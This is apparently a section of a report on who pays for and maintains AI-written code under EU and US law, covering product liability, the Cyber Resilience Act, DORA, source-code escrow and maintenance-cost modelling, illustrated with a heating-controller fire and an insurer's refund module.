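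Code that a model wrote before the controller was sold is a harder case. The owner might argue that the routine is a component and that the provider produced it. The provider could answer that it supplied text, which is information, and that the customer decided what to build with it. It could also use a defence for component makers whose customer's design or instructions led to the defect. The owner might instead argue that the coding agent was itself a defective product because it wrote dangerous firmware. A court would then have to decide how much safety the public can expect from a tool whose users know it makes mistakes and are supposed to test the results. If the agent was on the market before 9 December 2026, the provider could also argue that the new rules don't apply to it, even though they apply to the controller.

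Either argument might succeed, but an owner has little reason to try them while the controller's maker is solvent. The maker can claim against the provider only within the limits of their contract, unless the provider is also liable under the directive. So the company that ships the code will usually end up paying for its faults.

### The abandoned EU rules on AI liability

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had led to what the AI did. Unlike the product rules, the directive could have applied to financial loss and to claims by businesses, where national law allowed them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

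The parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about AI liability rules in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal of the proposed rules "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability act that also covers AI testing and development. She compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which she said nobody would call innovative. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

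The AI Act regulates what companies must do before and while they sell AI systems, but it gives people who have been harmed no general right to compensation. The EU's new product liability rules already cover defective AI systems that injure people or damage property. The AI liability directive proposed in 2022 would have helped with claims that those rules leave out, such as financial loss and discrimination.

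The proposal would probably have done little for either example here. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and a coding agent is unlikely to count as one. The insurer's customers have a contract, so they don't need to prove fault. A revived proposal would matter more to someone who lost money because of a stranger's AI-written code.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on product liability, so who pays depends on the state. An influential 1998 restatement of the law defines a product as something tangible, but extends the term to other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Courts have readily applied product liability to software inside a physical product. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million after a 2005 Toyota Camry sped up and crashed, killing a passenger. Michael Barr, a software expert, had examined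 the car's throttle control code and described its faults to the jury. An American whose heating controller caught fire could bring a similar case, whether a person or an AI had written the firmware.

Product liability for standalone software is less certain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, where the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That early ruling decided only whether the case could go ahead, and it concerned a death. For purely financial loss, most states apply a rule much like the English one, and licence terms like Timberline's remain a strong defence against customers' claims.

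The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for a federal law that would make companies liable for insecure software and stop them from excluding that liability by contract, but Congress passed no such law while Biden was in office. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The bill is aimed at harm from AI systems themselves, so applying it to ordinary code that an AI once wrote would raise much the same questions as applying the EU directive would.

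States also set their own cut-off dates. In Texas, most product claims expire 15 years after the sale, and some states have no such limit. The owner of a controller sold in Texas in 2027 could therefore still sue over a fire in 2039. For an identical controller sold in the EU, the deadline would usually have passed in 2037.

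## Who must keep the code in repair

The owner of the burnt house can claim compensation only after the fire. Correcting the counter fault in 2031 would have prevented it. Liability gives the controller's maker a reason to make that repair, but other rules decide whether the maker has a duty to do so and how long that duty lasts. Whoever has the duty also needs the time and money to fulfill it.

### What upkeep costs

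Even when nobody adds anything to a program, people still have to fix bugs, tidy the code and move to new versions of the components it uses. James Shore's *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* models how this work grows with the amount of code. It assumes that each month of writing code leads to 10 days of upkeep in the following year and 5 days in every year after that. In this model, a new team starts by spending all its time on new features. After 31 months it spends more than half its time on upkeep, and after ten years it has only about an eighth left for anything new.

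The arithmetic is easier to follow with a flat 5 days a year. Suppose the insurer has one developer, who works 240 days a year (20 a month) on a billing system that already contains 24 months' worth of code. Upkeep takes 24 × 5 = 120 days, which leaves 120 days, or six months, for new code. A year later the system contains 30 months' worth, and upkeep takes 150 days. If *N* is the number of months' worth of code and *c* the days of upkeep each needs per year, the time left for new code is

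$$240 - cN$$

The table shows how much new code the developer writes each year, measured in months of work at the old speed.

| Year | No AI | AI doubles writing speed | It also halves upkeep of new code | It also halves upkeep of all code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 10.1 |

If the AI doubles writing speed but doesn't reduce upkeep, the developer is writing less new code by the third year than without it. If each month's worth of code needs 5 days of upkeep a year, one developer can look after at most 48 months' worth, and a faster agent only brings them to that limit sooner. Shore argues that to stay ahead, a team that writes twice as fast needs code that takes half as much work to maintain. In his version of the model, doubled output with unchanged upkeep per line brings a team back to its old productivity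 after 19 months. If upkeep per line also doubles, this takes five months. Giving up the agent doesn't help much, because the team loses the speed but still has to maintain the code.

The model has weak points. Shore's figures come from an imagined survey of 50 developers, though he thinks the exact numbers don't matter and that the pattern matches the start-ups he advised, which slowed down after five to nine years. The model assumes that nobody deletes code, the team never grows and every fault gets fixed, but Shore admits that real teams leave bugs alone, hire people or start again. It also treats all code alike, whereas the refund module might need an hour of upkeep a year and a connection to a bank's payment system far more. And a team that writes its code sooner can use it sooner. Over the three years in the table, the developer with the faster agent writes 21 months' worth of code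 and the one without writes about 14.

Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, which combines economic modelling with interviews in several industries, including insurance. In their model, performance rises briefly, but technical debt then outweighs the gain unless companies make reducing it part of everyday work. They expect the worst results where inexperienced developers use AI on old systems. The study of projects that adopted Cursor had similar results.

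The best reply is in the table's last column, where AI reduces the upkeep of old code as well as new. Shore accepts in a postscript that AI might make maintenance more productive. There is some evidence that it does. Airbnb converted its test files quickly with AI, and agents already make a large share of the bug fixes to AI-written code. Anderson and colleagues quote an engineer who complained in 2025 that AI couldn't see a company's existing code, but agents now read the repository before they change it. None of this measures a team's total upkeep over several years, so the size of the saving is still a guess.

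The saving will probably be large for work that software can check, such as moving to a new version of a library when the tests are good. It will be small for the repair the refund module most needs, because somebody has to decide whether the cancellation day counts, and a faster agent doesn't speed up that decision.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Companies are tempted to stop upkeep when it is expensive. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) limits how soon they can stop when security is at stake. It covers hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks, so it would cover a heating controller that people can switch on from their phones.

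The manufacturer has to set a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Until then, the manufacturer must test the product's security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally supply the updates free of charge. Where possible, it must send security updates separately from new features.

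The table applies the time limits to a controller that reaches the market in March 2030 and should last 12 years.

| Duty | How long it lasts | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Fix vulnerabilities | The support period | Until March 2042 |
| Keep each security update available | 10 years from its release, or the rest of the support period if longer | An update from March 2035 until March 2045 |
| Keep the technical documents | 10 years from the sale, or the support period if longer | Until March 2042 |

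Those documents must describe the product's design, how its parts fit together, the security risks, the tests and the reasons for the length of the support period. A maker whose agents wrote the firmware must complete the design section even if no employee knows the design, but it could have an AI write the description from the code. The Act doesn't require prompts or session records.

Manufacturers also have to draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components. It must include at least the top-level components, which the product uses directly. If the firmware uses a networking library that in turn uses an encryption library, the list may leave out the encryption library. When someone finds a flaw in a listed component, the manufacturer can quickly tell which products contain it. This works less well if an agent wrote its own version of a well-known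 routine instead of importing the library, because that code may have the same flaw but would not be listed.

Fines for neglecting these duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the duty to send out repairs covers only vulnerabilities, which the Act defines as weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. The counter fault that leaves a heater on for seven weeks would probably not qualify unless an attacker could trigger it. The Act refers such dangers to the EU's general product safety rules, which require a manufacturer who learns that a consumer product is dangerous to correct or recall it. Neither set of rules would require a repair if the controller merely kept rooms two degrees too cold.

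### The dates now in force

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Products that reach the market earlier are exempt from the main duties unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date. The controller that burned down the house went to a shop on 1 March 2027, so its maker would never have had to provide a support period for it. If the maker had sent out the 2031 update for industrial heaters, though, the Act would probably have applied from then on. The neighbour's identical controller, from 2030, would have had support from the start.

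Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer that learns of an attack through a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that these duties also cover products already on the market. The maker of an old controller may therefore have to report an attack on the controller without having to repair it.

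The Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 changed no duties or dates (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). Since 2 August, a separate provision has coordinated the Act with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*). The technical standards detailing how manufacturers can comply are running late, and a draft amendment from July would postpone this year's deadlines for writing them by two months (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back*, 2026).

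### Software a company builds for itself

The Act doesn't apply to the refund module. The Act's duties depend on a product being made available on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The insurer runs the module on its own computers and doesn't supply it to anyone else. The new product liability rules are broader on this point and can cover software made for internal use.

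If the insurer gave customers an app that showed their refund, the Act might then cover the module as part of the app. A free app can count as a commercial supply, and the Act also covers processing on the company's servers if the manufacturer designed it and the app couldn't perform one of its functions without it. In that case, the insurer would have to protect the module against attackers, but could go on refunding €264.

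### What insurers must do about legacy systems

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, most insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It makes each firm's management body, usually its board, ultimately responsible for the risks of the firm's computer systems. The board can't pass that responsibility to the developer who committed the module or to the company whose model wrote it.

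All but the smallest firms must assess the risks of every legacy system at least once a year, as well as before and after connecting it to anything new. *DORA033*, an answer from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, explains that a new connection includes any change that can add dependencies or vulnerabilities. If the insurer connected its old billing system to a chat assistant in 2031 so that customers could cancel by message, it would have to assess the system before and after the change.

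DORA defines a legacy system as one that has reached the end of its life but is still in use, and that either the firm can't upgrade or repair, for technical or commercial reasons, or its supplier no longer supports. Unlike the definitions programmers use, this one doesn't depend on whether anybody understands the code. It also doesn't depend on whether the model that generated the code has been retired. The refund module is a short piece of Python that any programmer could change, so it would probably not be a legacy system even if nobody at the insurer had ever read it. It could become part of one if the insurer never moved to a newer version of Python, since each version receives security fixes for only about five years.

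Other rules would help the auditor more. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which fills in DORA's details, requires firms to record who owns each system, which part of the business it serves and when outside support for it ends. Firms must also record the purpose, scope and expected outcome of each change, and the people who approve a change must be independent of those who request or make it. The department concerned must approve a new system's requirements, particularly those on security. The 2036 auditor should therefore find a named owner for the module and an entry from March 2026.

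That entry might say only "refund unused days". DORA aims to keep systems secure and running, but a module can be secure and running and still underpay every customer by a euro. The rules also require tests of whether a system performs as intended, but in this case nobody had decided what the insurer intended. Amendments under discussion wouldn't change this. The one Linklaters describes would create a single place for companies to report incidents.

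### A supplier that goes bankrupt

Suppose the insurer had instead bought the module from a small software company whose agents wrote most of its code, and the company went bankrupt in 2030. If the Cyber Resilience Act covers the module, the company must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. But the Act doesn't require anyone else to maintain the module for the rest of its support period.

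DORA puts the burden on the customer. Before signing a contract for an important service, a financial firm has to consider what would happen if the supplier went bankrupt. It also needs a tested plan for moving to another supplier or doing the work itself. The contract must let the firm recover its data in a usable form. But recovering data doesn't give the firm the source code, so the insurer could get back its list of cancellations and still be unable to change the program that calculates the refunds.

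### Source-code escrow

Escrow is a way to close that gap. The supplier deposits its source code with an independent company, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing support. The customer also needs a licence to change the code. Ideally, the supplier grants it when the parties sign the contract, because whoever takes charge of the supplier if it goes bankrupt may refuse to do so.

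An ordinary escrow deposit contains the source code, the components it uses and instructions for building a working program. That may be enough when the customer can hire someone who worked for the supplier. If agents wrote the code, the former staff may know little about it, so the deposit needs to contain more of what they would otherwise have explained.

| What to deposit | What the insurer could do with it |
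|---|---|
| Source code with its full Git history | Find when a line changed and who committed it |
| Copies of all components | Build the program after a component disappears from the internet |
| Tests and a readable list of expected results | Check whether a repair has altered any refunds |
| Specification and decision records | Learn what the supplier meant the program to do, and why |
| Session transcripts, with the names of the models | Look for choices that nobody wrote down elsewhere |
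| Standing instructions for the supplier's agents | Give a later agent the same conventions |
| List of known faults | Avoid having to discover them again |

The supplier can't deposit a model that belongs to another company, and the insurer wouldn't need it. But if the supplier regenerates its program from a specification, the deposit must also include the last generated version.

Deposits go out of date quickly when agents make many changes, so the supplier should send a new one automatically with every release. The insurer should also test them. It could ask a programmer who has never seen the system, working with a current AI agent, to build the software from a deposit on an empty computer and make one small change. If they can't, the insurer can still ask the supplier for whatever is missing. The agreement must also allow this use of AI. A standard confidentiality clause could forbid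 the insurer from sending the source code to any outside company, including an AI provider, which would take away its cheapest means of repair.

Escrow costs money, so for a small module the insurer would do better to buy the source code outright and receive a copy with each release. Escrow makes more sense for large systems whose suppliers won't hand over their code while still in business.

### An abandoned open-source component

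Suppose the billing system relies on an open-source library for handling dates, and its only maintainer stops work in 2029. The insurer has no contract with that person and can claim nothing from them. A new maintainer may never appear, as the studies of abandoned projects showed.

The Cyber Resilience Act places no duty on volunteers who contribute code to somebody else's open-source project, or on projects that nobody tries to make money from. It places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report attacks on software it helps to develop. It can't be fined under the Act, and it may stop supporting a project because it doesn't have to set a support period.

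A manufacturer that builds the library into a product has the full duty. It must first take reasonable care, which can include checking whether the library still gets regular security updates. If it later finds a vulnerability, it must tell the maintainer, fix the problem and share the fix where appropriate. It must still make the repair if the maintainer has gone. Several manufacturers may fix the same abandoned library separately unless one of them takes over the project.

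The insurer isn't a manufacturer, but DORA's detailed rules require it to keep track of open-source libraries in its important systems and to watch for new versions. After 2029 this library would have no new versions. The insurer could move to another library, keep a copy of the old one and repair it itself, or have an agent write a replacement. An agent might write the replacement in an afternoon, but it would lack the old library's years of use, and the insurer would first have to run the two side by side in case some refunds changed. Keeping a copy and repairing only what needs it looks safer, and agents make that much cheaper than it used to be.

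### A tool that one employee built

In 2027 a claims clerk who can't program asks an AI agent for a small tool that picks out disputed cancellations and drafts a reply to each customer. It works well, and by 2029 twelve colleagues use it every day. The clerk resigns in 2030. The IT department has never heard of the tool, and nobody still in the claims department knows where its code is.

DORA applies to the tool, but the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't, because the insurer uses the tool only internally. DORA's detailed rules on development, testing and source code review also cover systems that "users outside the ICT function" build or manage, in proportion to the risk. The insurer should therefore have tested the tool, approved it and given it an owner. A haulage firm outside the financial sector, with the same tool and twelve users, would have no such duty under either law.

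The rule is hard to follow when the IT department doesn't know that the tool exists. The same rules also require the insurer to promptly withdraw a departing employee's access, so if the tool runs under the clerk's account, it may stop working on the day the clerk leaves. Blaming the clerk would be unfair, because nobody asked them to maintain software and their managers let twelve people depend on the tool.

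Banning such tools would probably make them even harder for the insurer to find. The insurer could let employees build what they like for themselves, but require them to register a tool before a second person uses it. Each registered tool would have a named owner and stop working after a year unless the owner renewed it. The twelve colleagues would then have had to ask by 2028 who was looking after the tool, while the clerk was still there to explain it.
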